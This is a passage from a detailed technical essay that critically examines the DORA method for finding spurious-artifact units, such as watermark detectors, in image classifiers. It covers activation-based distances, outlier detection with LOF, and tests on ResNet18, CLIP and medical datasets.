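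Unequal baselines can also make a less similar pair look closer than a more similar one. In the examples above, the unrelated pair with a baseline of 10 has a distance of 0.16, while the weakly related pair with no baseline has a distance of 0.51. In the layer-wise version, a few units with large raw activations can dominate every comparison. Subtracting each unit's average over all the synthetic inputs generated for the layer would be a partial remedy and requires no dataset, but Bykov and colleagues do not do this.

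### Distances that use every image

The more usual way to compare two units is to run a whole dataset through the network and check whether their activations rise and fall together. Bykov and colleagues tested the EA distance against three measures of this kind. The Minkowski distance adds up the differences between the two units' standardized activations over all $N$ images. If $a_{i,t}$ is the standardized activation of unit $i$ on image $t$, the distance is

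$$d_M = \sqrt[p]{\sum_{t=1}^{N} |a_{i,t} - a_{j,t}|^p}$$

A larger $p$ gives more weight to the images on which the units differ most. The Pearson distance uses the correlation coefficient $\rho$, which is 1 when the activations rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relationship and −1 when one falls in proportion as the other rises:

$$d_P(f_i, f_j) = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

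The Spearman distance has the same form but replaces each activation with its rank, so a few extreme values can't dominate the result.

For standardized activations, the Pearson correlation is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, each listing one unit's activations on every image. The Pearson and EA distances therefore use the same formula, but the EA vectors contain only average activations over the images that most excite some unit.

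This makes a large difference for rare artifacts. Suppose two units' activations are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, except that both rise by 5 on the one image in a thousand that has a watermark. Their correlation over the whole dataset is only about 0.02, which gives a Pearson distance of 0.70, almost the same as for unrelated units. The watermark would change the Spearman distance even less. The natural EA distance is about 0.49 if each top-activating input is the strongest of 200 images, and about 0.10 if it is the strongest of 5,000.

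The EA distance is also easier to explain than a correlation over 50,000 images, because a person can look at the few images behind it. Bykov and colleagues found that ResNet18's "zebra" and "lionfish" units had a small EA distance, although one animal is a mammal and the other a fish. The ten top-activating inputs for each unit showed why, since both animals have black and white stripes and each unit activated strongly on the other's images.

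However, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) warn in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* that two concepts can share the same top images and yet be entirely uncorrelated on the rest. They compared concepts across pairs of networks. They broke down each network's activations into a small number of concepts, used one network's activations to predict how strongly the other's concepts appeared in each image patch, and correlated the predictions with the true values. To show how concepts that share top images differ, they display the images for which the prediction was much too high or much too low, leaving out the ten strongest images. A similar display could help someone check whether two units with a small EA distance really detect the same thing.

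Some work still matches units by correlation. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) studies "Rosetta neurons", units in different networks whose activations are correlated, and uses top-activating images only afterwards, to judge what each unit responds to.

### Agreement with human categories

Bykov and colleagues tested the distances on many logit units at once, because training assigns each logit unit to a named class and its concept is therefore already known. They checked whether units for similar classes were close together, judging similarity mainly by WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, but for CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny images in 100 classes, they matched the class names to WordNet entries themselves.

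They derived three distances from the hierarchy. The shortest-path distance $l(c_i, c_j)$ counts the steps between two classes. The Leacock-Chodorow distance adjusts this count for the depth of the hierarchy, $T$, but in the form that Bykov and colleagues give, the depth cancels out:

$$\log\frac{l(c_i, c_j) + 1}{2T} - \log\frac{1}{2T} = \log\left(l(c_i, c_j) + 1\right)$$

The first two distances therefore put every pair of classes in the same order and are not independent tests. The Wu-Palmer distance also considers how specific the classes' nearest common ancestor is. If $r$ is the top of the hierarchy and $a$ is that ancestor, then

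$$d_{WP}(c_i, c_j) = 1 - \frac{2\, l(r, a)}{l(r, c_i) + l(r, c_j)}$$

Suppose two classes are both ten steps below the top and share an ancestor nine steps down, as two breeds of dog might. Their Wu-Palmer distance is 1 − 18/20, or 0.1. Two classes three steps down with an ancestor two steps down are also two steps apart, but their distance is 1 − 4/6, or 0.33, because their shared ancestor is less specific.

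The fourth standard was Word2Vec, which represents words as vectors learned from the contexts where they appear in text. For class names of several words, Bykov and colleagues used the largest distance between any two of the words.

Bykov and colleagues compared each standard with each distance between units using the Mantel test, which measures the correlation between two tables of distances. The pairs of classes aren't independent, since every class appears in many of them, so the test calculates significance by repeatedly shuffling the classes in one table and recalculating the correlation. They tested eight networks for each dataset, including two transformers for ImageNet. The table gives the average correlation over the four standards and eight networks.

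| Distance between units | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Minkowski ($p = 1$) | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Pearson | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Spearman | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Natural EA, pair-wise | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Natural EA, layer-wise | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Synthetic EA, pair-wise | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Synthetic EA, layer-wise | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The natural layer-wise distance had the highest correlation for each of the 16 networks. Its correlation exceeded that of the Pearson distance by between 0.02 (AlexNet) and 0.15 (Inception V3 and the CIFAR-100 version of ResNet9).

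The synthetic distance did less well. Its layer-wise version had a lower correlation than the Pearson distance for 14 of the 16 networks, and on CIFAR-100 its average correlation was below those of all three conventional measures. For ShuffleNet V2 on ImageNet, the correlation was only 0.16. Bykov and colleagues describe the synthetic distance as on a par with the measures that need data, which is roughly true of the ImageNet averages. It is still useful when no dataset is available, since the conventional measures can't be computed without one.

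Bykov and colleagues chose the settings for this comparison, such as the number of inputs and optimization steps, using ResNet18 on ImageNet and the same four standards. This could favour the EA distance, because the Pearson and Spearman distances have no settings to adjust. But the choice of settings doesn't seem to explain the result, because the natural layer-wise distance led the Pearson distance by less on ResNet18 (0.05) than on the other seven ImageNet networks (0.08 on average).

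It is less clear that the gain comes from using the strongest inputs. The pair-wise natural distance beat the Pearson distance by only 0.02 on both datasets, and most of the gain appeared when the vectors included the other units in the layer. A conventional measure could also use those units, for instance by comparing two units' lists of correlations with all the others. Bykov and colleagues did not test such a measure, so part of the gain may come from using more units rather than extreme inputs.

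A high correlation with WordNet also doesn't show that a distance is good at finding artifacts. If two unrelated classes both depend on a watermark, a useful distance should place their units close together, but WordNet places the classes far apart. Detecting the shared watermark would then lower the measured agreement, and a distance that matched WordNet perfectly would miss it. Shared stripes have the same effect, since "zebra" and "lionfish" are far apart in any hierarchy of animals. Bykov and colleagues caution against treating agreement with human categories as the ultimate goal, because networks can solve a task differently from people without relying on anything spurious. The comparison shows that the EA distance captures meaningful similarities between classes. Showing that it helps find artifacts requires a separate test, in which an outlier detector has to pick out units known to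 be unusual.

### What the strongest inputs leave out

Bykov and colleagues concede that relying on a unit's strongest inputs may oversimplify, because it ignores features that moderately activate the unit or suppress it. They say the distance still works well in their experiments, and that the simplification is most reasonable for units whose activations can't be negative, such as those in layers with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

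Images that moderately activate a unit often look different from those that activate it most strongly. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method for describing units automatically, the descriptions tended to match images from the top 0.1% of a unit's activations. Images from the top 1% and 5% often showed concepts only slightly related to the description. Simple features such as colours persisted further down the ranking than complex ones. This is partly expected, since a dataset may contain only a few examples of a complex concept, so even a unit that detects the concept will have other images next in its ranking.

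These moderate activations also affect the network's answers. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set the activation of each channel in ResNet-50 to zero, one channel at a time, and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image in ImageNet's validation set. The loss is the error score that training tries to reduce. They combined the two changes into an impact $I(x)$ for each image, then calculated how much of the channel's total impact came from the fraction $\beta$ of images that activated it most:

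$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } \beta} |I(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all } x} |I(x)|}$$

On average, the top 100 images (0.2%) accounted for 1.5% of a channel's impact. The top 2% accounted for 10%, the top 10% for 31%, and the top half for 77%. The top images mattered more in the last group of layers, where the top 10% accounted for 39%. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), masking lower ranges of activation in a feature extractor's last layer changed predictions about as much as masking the narrow top range.

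This is strong evidence against describing a whole unit by its top images, but weaker evidence against using them to search for artifacts. Oikarinen and Weng's measure adds up absolute changes, so many tiny effects on ordinary images can outweigh a few large effects on unusual ones. If a watermark appears on one image in a thousand, even a unit that specifically detects watermarks may have most of its measured impact on images without one. An auditor would still want to know about its response to the watermark.

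A more serious problem arises when a unit responds only moderately to the artifact. Oikarinen and Weng found that unit 136 in the last group of layers of ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Someone who looked only at the top images would miss the dogs. They would likewise miss the watermarks in a unit that responded strongly to dogs and moderately to watermarks, and that unit's EA distances would probably resemble those of an ordinary dog unit.

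Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a unit by a weighted sum of concepts that predicts its activation on any image, such as a large weight for "snowmobile" plus smaller weights for other concepts. For units in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, their best version's predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method they tested. But replacing the true activations with the predicted ones preserved only about 7% of a unit's effect on the network's loss, where 0% is no better than always using the unit's average activation. Describing a unit's full range of activations is therefore still difficult. It also requires a list of concepts, which could leave out an unexpected artifact.

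In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for the combination of labelled concepts that best matched the image regions in each range. Some ranges received only generic labels, such as "black or blue or grey", which the procedure also produced for untrained networks. The paper calls these ranges unspecialized.

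In ResNet18, where the tested units had a ReLU, the lowest activation range was unspecialized for 93% of units, the second lowest for 37%, the third for 1%, and the top two for none. Ignoring the weakest activations in a ReLU layer therefore loses little, as Bykov and colleagues suggest, but ignoring the middle ones can lose specific concepts. In some units, the middle ranges contain a more general version of the same concept. For example, one unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. But another unit responded to different concepts in different ranges, including windmills, closets and amusement parks.

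When La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand, about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations found 31%. La Rosa and colleagues note that such judgments are subjective, so these figures are only rough. The pattern may also hold in language models, where *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that most units that respond to several concepts do so at different typical activation levels, with limited overlap.

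Units without a ReLU raise a different problem because their activations can be negative. La Rosa and colleagues tested such units in DenseNet161 and found that the unspecialized activations were near zero, in the middle of the range. The range with the most negative activations was unspecialized for only 5% of units, so strong suppression usually had a specific cause.

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies units that respond to the absence of a concept. Such a unit receives a positive signal from one concept and a negative signal from another. It is most active when the first is present and the second is missing, so its strongest inputs can show only the first. Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the last layer before the class scores and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. In ResNet-50, the average activation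 was 0.18 without a patch and 0.16 with a random one. It fell to 0.03 with a patch chosen for activating the unit least. The suppressing patches for a unit often showed features of closely related classes. For example, features of Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppressed a unit that helped the network recognize border collies.

Spurious concepts can also work by suppression. Hesse and colleagues trained a skin lesion classifier on images in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant lesion did. The network learned to call lesions malignant when the patch was missing. On test images without patches, it classified 99% of malignant lesions correctly but only 4% of benign ones.

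Hesse and colleagues then retrained the network with a penalty for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. Accuracy on patch-free images rose from 51% to 77%. But when they put patches on the malignant lesions, the network recognized only 17% of them, because it still used the patch as evidence against malignancy. Adding a penalty for this second use raised that figure to 43% and accuracy on patch-free images to 81%, the same as for a network trained without the bias.

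The strongest inputs of the "malignant" logit unit would show lesions without patches, so nobody looking at them would suspect that patches mattered. The EA distance can still capture some of this effect. If another unit detects the patches, its top-activating inputs will contain them, and the "malignant" unit's negative response will appear in the RAVs. With standardized activations, this can push the distance between the two units above 0.707. A ReLU removes most of this information by setting negative activations to zero, so an input that suppresses a unit looks the same as one that has no effect on it. Suppression is therefore hardest to see in the layers where the authors' reply is most convincing.

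Hesse and colleagues recommend looking for the inputs that minimize a unit's activation, measured before any ReLU, as well as those that maximize it. Synthetic minimizing inputs require no dataset, so a researcher could add them to DORA with roughly the extra compute needed to generate a second set of images for each unit.

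## Flagging unusual units, and a test with known answers

A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, so a person can't find unusual units by checking the distances one by one. An outlier detector reduces the distances to one score per unit, and a person then inspects the units with the highest scores. Bykov and colleagues tested five detectors on a network trained to recognize both handwritten digits and ordinary objects, where they knew in advance which units should stand out.

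### The Local Outlier Factor

Bykov and colleagues searched pretrained networks using the Local Outlier Factor (LOF), a detector that Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced in *LOF* (2000). LOF compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours. It needs only the distances between points, so it can use a table of EA distances directly.

The comparison with neighbours matters because some groups are tighter than others. Breunig and colleagues give an example with 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, and a single point just outside the tight cluster. That point is closer to the tight cluster than the points in the loose cluster are to one another, so any fixed distance cut-off that catches it also catches many points in the loose cluster. LOF can flag that point without flagging the loose cluster. A layer of a vision network could have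 a similar structure, with a tight group of dog units and a looser group of household-object units.

The calculation starts by finding the $k$ nearest neighbours of each unit $p$, a set written $N_k(p)$. The distance from $p$ to the furthest of these neighbours is its $k$-distance, $d_k(p)$. The next step replaces very short distances with a slightly longer one, the reachability distance:

$$\text{reach}_k(p, o) = \max\{d_k(o),\; d(p, o)\}$$

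If $p$ is far from its neighbour $o$, this is just the distance between them. If $p$ is very close to $o$, it is the $k$-distance of $o$, which stops small accidental differences within a group from affecting the result. The density around $p$ is the inverse of its average reachability distance:

$$\text{lrd}_k(p) = 1 \Big/ \left( \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \text{reach}_k(p, o) \right)$$

The LOF is the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of the unit itself:

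$$\text{LOF}_k(p) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\text{lrd}_k(o)}{\text{lrd}_k(p)}$$

Suppose a layer has three dog units, A, B and C, and a watermark unit, W. A and B are 0.2 apart, and C is 0.3 from each of them. W is 0.6 from A and B and 0.7 from C. With $k = 2$, the calculation gives these results:

| Unit | Two nearest neighbours | Average reachability distance | Density | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
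| A | B and C | 0.3 | 3.33 | 1 |
| B | A and C | 0.3 | 3.33 | 1 |
| C | A and B | 0.3 | 3.33 | 1 |
| W | A and B | 0.6 | 1.67 | 2 |

The reachability distance from A to B is 0.3 rather than 0.2, because B's second-nearest neighbour is 0.3 away. The watermark unit has an LOF of 2 because it is twice as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs.

An LOF score near 1 means a unit is normal, and the score has no fixed upper limit. The *LocalOutlierFactor* documentation page for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, has an example with the numbers −1.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 101.1. With $k = 2$, the last number has an LOF of 73. EA distances never exceed 1, so scores this high are unlikely unless the unit's neighbours are almost identical to one another.

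Breunig and colleagues proved lower and upper bounds on a unit's LOF. The lower bound is the unit's smallest reachability distance to a neighbour divided by the largest that any neighbour has to its own neighbours. The upper bound is the unit's largest divided by the neighbours' smallest. For example, if a watermark unit's reachability distances range from 0.65 to 0.71, and its neighbours' range from 0.40 to 0.60, its LOF is between 1.08 and 1.78, so it could be a clear outlier or hardly one at all.

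A unit that has nothing in common with the rest of its layer is not always an outlier by LOF. If all the units in a layer were unrelated, each would be at an EA distance of about 0.707 from every other, and all would have an LOF of about 1. A watermark detector stands out only if its nearest neighbours are much closer to other units than to the detector.

The result also depends on $k$. With fewer than 10 neighbours, points that are evenly scattered can look like outliers by chance, and a unit's score can rise and fall as $k$ increases. Breunig and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the LOF for a range of $k$ values and ranking points by their highest score. Bykov and colleagues used only $k = 20$ in their searches of pretrained networks.

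### Deciding how many units to flag

LOF ranks the units but doesn't set a cut-off for flagging them. Bykov and colleagues set one with a contamination parameter, the share of units to flag. At 1%, the resulting threshold flags about five units in a layer of 512 and about 13 in a layer of 1,280.

The researcher therefore chooses the number of suspects, regardless of how many artifact detectors the layer has. A layer with none still yields five suspects out of 512. If it has two, at least three of the five suspects are false alarms, even when the ranking is perfect. If it has 30, the list misses at least 25. In one pretrained network, a unit sensitive to Latin text appeared on the list only after Bykov and colleagues raised the contamination from 1% to 3.5%.

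The alternative in scikit-learn is a fixed threshold, which flags every unit with an LOF above 1.5. A clean layer can then have no flagged units. But a unit whose average reachability distance is 0.7 is flagged only if its neighbours' average is below about 0.47, so the fixed threshold could miss a watermark detector in a layer of varied units. Researchers can avoid relying on either cut-off by inspecting units from the highest LOF down, as time allows, and reporting how many they inspected.

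### Mapping a layer

An outlier score shows that a unit is isolated but not which units are nearest to it. Bykov and colleagues therefore also map each layer in what they call a representation atlas. Each unit is a dot, and units with a small EA distance between them should appear close together.

Bykov and colleagues make the map with UMAP, a method for displaying complicated data in two dimensions. UMAP links each unit to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the dots so that linked units are close together and others are further apart. They chose it over two older methods, t-SNE and principal component analysis, partly because it is fast and has few settings to adjust. Their map of ResNet18's 1,000 logit units, based on synthetic inputs, shows clusters of similar classes when they colour the dots by WordNet category.

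A researcher searching for artifacts can use the map in two main ways. After confirming that one unit detects watermarks, they can inspect the units around it, which may respond to watermarks too. They can also look for small, separate clusters, including ones too large for LOF to flag.

A flat map can't preserve all the distances in a layer, though. Gaps between distant clusters are especially unreliable, and two units with a large EA distance may appear close together. It is safer to calculate outlier scores from the original distances and check any pattern on the map against them.

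### Four other detectors

Besides LOF, Bykov and colleagues tested four detectors that define isolation in different ways. Most of them take a list of features for each item as input, and a unit's distances to all the other units can serve as this list.

The angle-based outlier detector measures the angles between lines drawn from one point to the others. From a point far outside a cluster, the other points lie in roughly the same direction, so the angles are small and vary little. Feature bagging runs a detector, usually LOF, many times on random subsets of the features and combines the scores.

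An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features. An outlier usually ends up alone after fewer splits than a point inside a cluster. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the region that contains most of the data and treats points outside it as unusual. According to scikit-learn's user guide *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, the one-class SVM is sensitive to outliers in the data used to draw the boundary, so it does not perform very well at detecting outliers without careful tuning.

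### Finding the digit units

For their controlled test, Bykov and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on both Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and MNIST, which has 10 classes of handwritten digits in white on black. They enlarged the digits to 64 by 64 pixels to match the photographs. The network had 210 logit units, and the detectors had to pick out the 10 digit units from the distances alone.

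The researchers kept the settings from their comparison with WordNet. They ran each detector 100 times and averaged the AUC, the chance that a digit unit has a higher outlier score than a Tiny ImageNet unit.

| Distance between units | Angle-based | Feature bagging | Isolation forest | LOF | One-class SVM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minkowski | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
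| Pearson | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Spearman | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Natural EA, pair-wise | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Natural EA, layer-wise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic EA, pair-wise | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Synthetic EA, layer-wise | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Three of the four EA versions did better on average than all the conventional distances. The pair-wise synthetic version is the most impressive because it reached a mean of 0.89 without any images from either dataset. This makes sense, since the synthetic images for digit units show simple strokes that look nothing like the patterns for photographic classes.

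The EA distance's advantage over the Pearson distance depends heavily on the detector. The pair-wise natural distance had a mean AUC 0.10 higher, but more than half of this gain came from the angle-based detector, where the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.91. With feature bagging the difference was only 0.01, and with the one-class SVM both distances reached 1.00. The Pearson distances therefore contained enough information to separate the digits perfectly, but the EA distance performed well with more of the detectors.

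The 100 repetitions provide little evidence of how reliable these figures are, because they varied the random choices within the detectors but used the same trained network each time. LOF makes no random choices, so its result never changed. Training several networks would have shown whether differences such as 0.90 against 0.87 were due to chance.

### The choice of detector

No detector was best for every distance. With the layer-wise natural distance, the AUC was 1.00 for the angle-based detector and feature bagging but only 0.67 for the one-class SVM. Yet the one-class SVM had the highest or joint highest AUC for five of the seven distances, despite its poor reputation for this kind of task. Feature bagging usually runs LOF repeatedly, but with the Pearson distance its AUC was 0.99, while LOF's was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

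Bykov and colleagues later used the layer-wise synthetic distance with LOF to look for watermark detectors in ResNet18. That combination had an AUC of 0.87 in this test, while the pair-wise synthetic distance with LOF reached 1.00. The layer-wise version had agreed better with WordNet, so the two tests favour different choices. The better distance in this test also depended on the kind of input, since with natural inputs LOF had an AUC of 0.96 using the layer-wise distance and 0.67 using the pair-wise distance.

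An AUC of 0.87 means that, on average, 26 of the 200 Tiny ImageNet units ranked above a digit unit. It doesn't show how useful a short list of the top-ranked units would be, because very different rankings can have the same AUC. If the same 26 units ranked above all ten digit units, a list of the top 1%, which is two or three units here, would contain no digit units. If eight digit units came first and the other two were far enough down the ranking to give the same AUC, every unit on the list would be a digit unit.

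With an unfamiliar network, a researcher has no known answers for checking the detectors. This is a problem for outlier detection in general. In a scikit-learn comparison, LOF and isolation forest each perform well on different datasets, but calculating their AUC requires correct labels. A detector that works on digits may not be the best one for watermarks. Researchers could run several detectors and inspect the highest-ranked units from each, but they would have more units to inspect, and Bykov and colleagues did not test such a combination.

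### How digits differ from artifacts

The digit test shows that the method can find unusual units, but the digit units are not spurious. The researchers trained the network to recognize digits, so a person who inspected these units would have to conclude that they were working as intended.

The digits were also much easier to separate than most artifacts would be. Each digit class had its own logit unit and thousands of training images that contained nothing else. A watermark usually appears on top of pictures of cartons and other objects instead of having its own class, and the network may represent it in hidden units that also respond to those objects. Such units would share something with ordinary units and so be closer to them. When Anders and colleagues added a grey patch to otherwise ordinary aeroplane pictures, an outlier detector failed to pick out the altered images, probably for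 a similar reason.

Rarity is another difference. If digits made up 10/210 of the evaluation images, matching their share of the classes, a block of 200 images would contain nine or ten digits on average. Nearly all the natural top-activating inputs for the digit units would then be digits. A watermark that appears on one image in a thousand would be missing from most blocks.

The test also used the output layer, while the later search for watermark detectors used the feature-extractor layer of ResNet18. Activations in that layer can't be negative, so the synthetic distance loses some of its information.

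### Why LOF can miss a large group

LOF can miss artifact detectors that form a tight group, even when they are very different from the rest of the layer. With $k = 20$, a unit in a tight group of more than 20 has all its nearest neighbours inside the group. Its local density is similar to theirs, so its LOF is close to 1, however far the group is from everything else. According to scikit-learn, outlier detectors of this kind assume that outliers lie in sparse regions and so can't form a dense cluster.

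The score falls gradually as a group approaches this size. Suppose that ordinary units are all 0.5 apart, while $m$ watermark detectors are 0.1 from one another and 0.7 from every ordinary unit. If the software uses exactly 20 neighbours and $m$ is at most 20, each watermark detector has $m - 1$ neighbours inside the group and $21 - m$ outside it.

Because the 20th neighbour is outside the group, every watermark detector has a $k$-distance of 0.7. The reachability distances inside the group are therefore also 0.7 instead of 0.1, and all the watermark detectors have a density of 1/0.7. Ordinary units have a density of 1/0.5, which is 1.4 times as high. The LOF of a watermark detector is the average of $m - 1$ ratios of 1 and $21 - m$ ratios of 1.4:

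$$\text{LOF} = \frac{(m - 1) \times 1 + (21 - m) \times 1.4}{20}$$

| Watermark detectors in the group | LOF of each one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1.02 |
| 21 or more | 1.00 |

Ordinary units have an LOF of exactly 1 in this example. In a real layer their scores would vary, and some might exceed 1.22, so a group of only ten watermark detectors could be missing from a list of the top 1%. The fixed threshold of 1.5 would not flag even a single watermark detector here.

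The MNIST test could not reveal this weakness because there are only ten digit units, fewer than 20. If Bykov and colleagues had used the 26 letters instead, and the letter units had formed a similarly tight group, LOF would probably have treated most of them as normal.

Increasing $k$ raises the limit, as Breunig and colleagues show with clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points. Points in the smallest cluster are strong outliers when $k$ is between 10 and 35. Points in the cluster of 35 become outliers only at $k = 45$, because their neighbourhoods first take in the nearby cluster of 10. A high enough $k$ would reveal a group of 35 watermark detectors, but it could also flag 35 legitimate bird units. The example also implies that two small groups near each other can keep each other from being flagged. If 12 units that detect Chinese text lay near 12 that detect Latin text, each unit would have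 23 others close by, enough to fill its neighbourhood of 20.

Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes undesired behaviour is not systematic. If many units in a layer share it, those units no longer look anomalous. The UMAP map offers some protection, because a person may notice a tight, separate cluster that LOF has scored as normal.

### Later tests with planted artifacts

Planting an artifact in the training images is a more realistic test than adding digit classes. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, did this with several medical datasets. They added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to some images of melanoma, a timestamp to some images of diseased digestive tracts, and extra brightness to some chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. Because each artifact appeared in only one class, the network could use it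 to recognize that class.

The researchers looked for outlier units in two ways. The first was DORA. In a ResNet50 trained to recognize melanoma, it found outlier units for rulers and white hair, which both occur naturally in the skin images. The second method compared units by their relevance, a measure of how much each unit contributes to a prediction. Two units were close if they contributed to predictions on the same images. The researchers used UMAP to plot the units by these distances and inspected the ones that stood apart.

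The relevance maps gave mixed results for the planted artifacts. For the black circle, a large set of outlier units responded to the dark border. For the timestamp, the map showed a coherent group of units, but Pahde and colleagues caution that such a dominant artifact may not clearly appear as an outlier. For the brightness artifact, they found no outlier units. They used another method to find units relevant to it, but the images representing those units did not make the brightness obvious.

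Brightness did affect the VGG16 network in this experiment, as its accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the researchers brightened test images from every class. Clustering the images by their relevance scores clearly revealed the affected X-rays, so the failure was specific to the search for outlier units. Brightness changes the whole image and has no shape of its own, which may make it hard to recognize in a unit's top-activating inputs.

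These experiments are closer to a real audit than the digit test, but they don't measure how well the search for units works. Pahde and colleagues judged the outlier units by eye and did not report how highly a detector ranked the units that responded to each artifact. They calculated an AUC for single units, but it measured how well a unit separated images with the artifact from those without it. They used labelled images to choose the best unit for each artifact, which an auditor unaware of the artifact could not do. Directions that combine many units generally separated the images better than the best single unit, so part of an artifact's representation may be spread across units that are not unusual individually.

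*The Deepfake Detective* (2025), a study of networks that detect manipulated images, offers another way to identify the relevant units. *The Deepfake Detective* (2025) varies the strength of an artifact and calculates the correlation $\rho_j$ between that strength and the activation of each unit $j$. It then averages the absolute values over the $D$ units of a layer:

$$S = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{j=1}^{D} |\rho_j|$$

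A high $S$ means that a known artifact affects many units strongly, but it doesn't show whether a search without labels would find those units. To test that, researchers could plant a watermark in the training data, use the individual correlations to identify the units that respond to it, and count how many of those units an outlier detector places in its top 1%. Repeating the search on a network trained without the watermark would show how often it produces convincing false alarms.

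## What the method found in widely used networks

Bykov and colleagues used DORA to search four pretrained networks. Three were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet (ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121), and the fourth was the ResNet50 version of CLIP. In all three ImageNet networks, the search led to units that respond to written characters. Bykov and colleagues regard these units as spurious because ImageNet has no class for watermarks.

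Bykov and colleagues posted the first version of *DORA* in June 2022 and the last in July 2023, so the experiments date from those years. Anders and colleagues had already reported the Chinese watermarks on ImageNet's carton pictures, so the watermark searches test whether someone can find a known artifact without looking at the training images. The searches are weaker evidence that the method uncovers artifacts nobody suspects.

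### A complete search of ResNet18

The first search covered the 512 units of ResNet18's feature-extractor layer. Bykov and colleagues generated five synthetic images for each unit, optimizing each image for 500 steps. They used these images to calculate the layer-wise EA distance between every pair of units, then inspected the 1% of units with the highest LOF scores.

Generating the images takes nearly all the computing time. The search needs 2,560 × 500 = 1.28 million optimization steps, and each step runs the network forwards and backwards once. Training a network on every ImageNet image once takes a similar number of runs, and training usually goes through the images dozens of times. The search therefore takes much less computation than training, and Bykov and colleagues ran it on Google Colab Pro, a rented cloud service.

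Bykov and colleagues write that LOF identified five outlier units, but they list six: 7, 99, 154, 160, 162 and 393. Six is probably right, because they also report six in their search of CLIP, where they flagged 0.25% of 2,048 units. That comes to 5.12, the same as 1% of 512.

Unit 154 stood out because its synthetic images contained strokes that looked like Chinese characters. Bykov and colleagues do not say what the other five units detect.

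### Testing units with added characters

To check whether unit 154 responds to characters, Bykov and colleagues built a dataset of images with and without them. They took a public sample of 1,000 ImageNet images and removed two, from the classes "carton" and "terrapin", that already had watermarks. They then copied each of the remaining 998 images and wrote seven random characters at a random place on the copy. One version used the 20 most common Chinese characters, and another used the English alphabet. Some units, particularly in CLIP, respond to specific words, so they used random strings to ensure that any response was to the characters themselves.

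Unit 154 separated the images with Chinese characters from the clean ones with an AUC of 0.94, the highest in the layer. Almost all of the 996,004 pairs behind this figure show two different pictures, so a high AUC requires the watermark to raise the activation by more than it usually varies from picture to picture. If the activations on both sets of images were normally distributed with the same spread, and the watermark raised the average by $\delta$ standard deviations, the AUC would be

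$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$. An AUC of 0.94 then corresponds to a rise of about 2.2 standard deviations. This is only a rough guide, because activations in this layer can't be negative and so aren't normally distributed.

The units closest to unit 154 by EA distance were also sensitive to the watermarks. Bykov and colleagues report a group of seven such units (154, 129, 347, 489, 81, 439 and 282). On their UMAP plot of the layer, units closer to this group tended to be more sensitive. The researchers also searched a million ImageNet training images for those that most strongly activated each of the seven units, and found pictures with Chinese watermarks among the top 15. This search showed that real watermarks strongly activate the units, whereas the test with added characters showed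 only that they respond to text.

The added text was large, which may have made the test easier. If the font size of 30 is in pixels, seven Chinese characters take up about 210 pixels of the image's 224-pixel width. Text that wide can raise a unit's response along a whole row of the 7 by 7 activation map, whereas averaging over the map would dilute the response to a small copyright tag. Latin letters are narrower than Chinese characters, so AUCs from the two versions are not directly comparable.

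The test also did not include other kinds of marks as a control. A unit that responds to any sharp lines drawn over a photograph could score well without detecting characters. Adding random scribbles of the same size and contrast would show how much of the response is specific to writing.

DORA found unit 154 without any images or labels, but confirming the finding required guessing what the unit detects and building a dataset to test the guess. Bykov and colleagues could guess because the unit's synthetic images looked like writing. If a unit's synthetic images look like nothing in particular, a researcher doesn't know what to add to the test images. Artifacts that look familiar are therefore easier to confirm, which may be one reason why all the units that Bykov and colleagues confirmed with a test respond to text.

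### Tracing the units to classes

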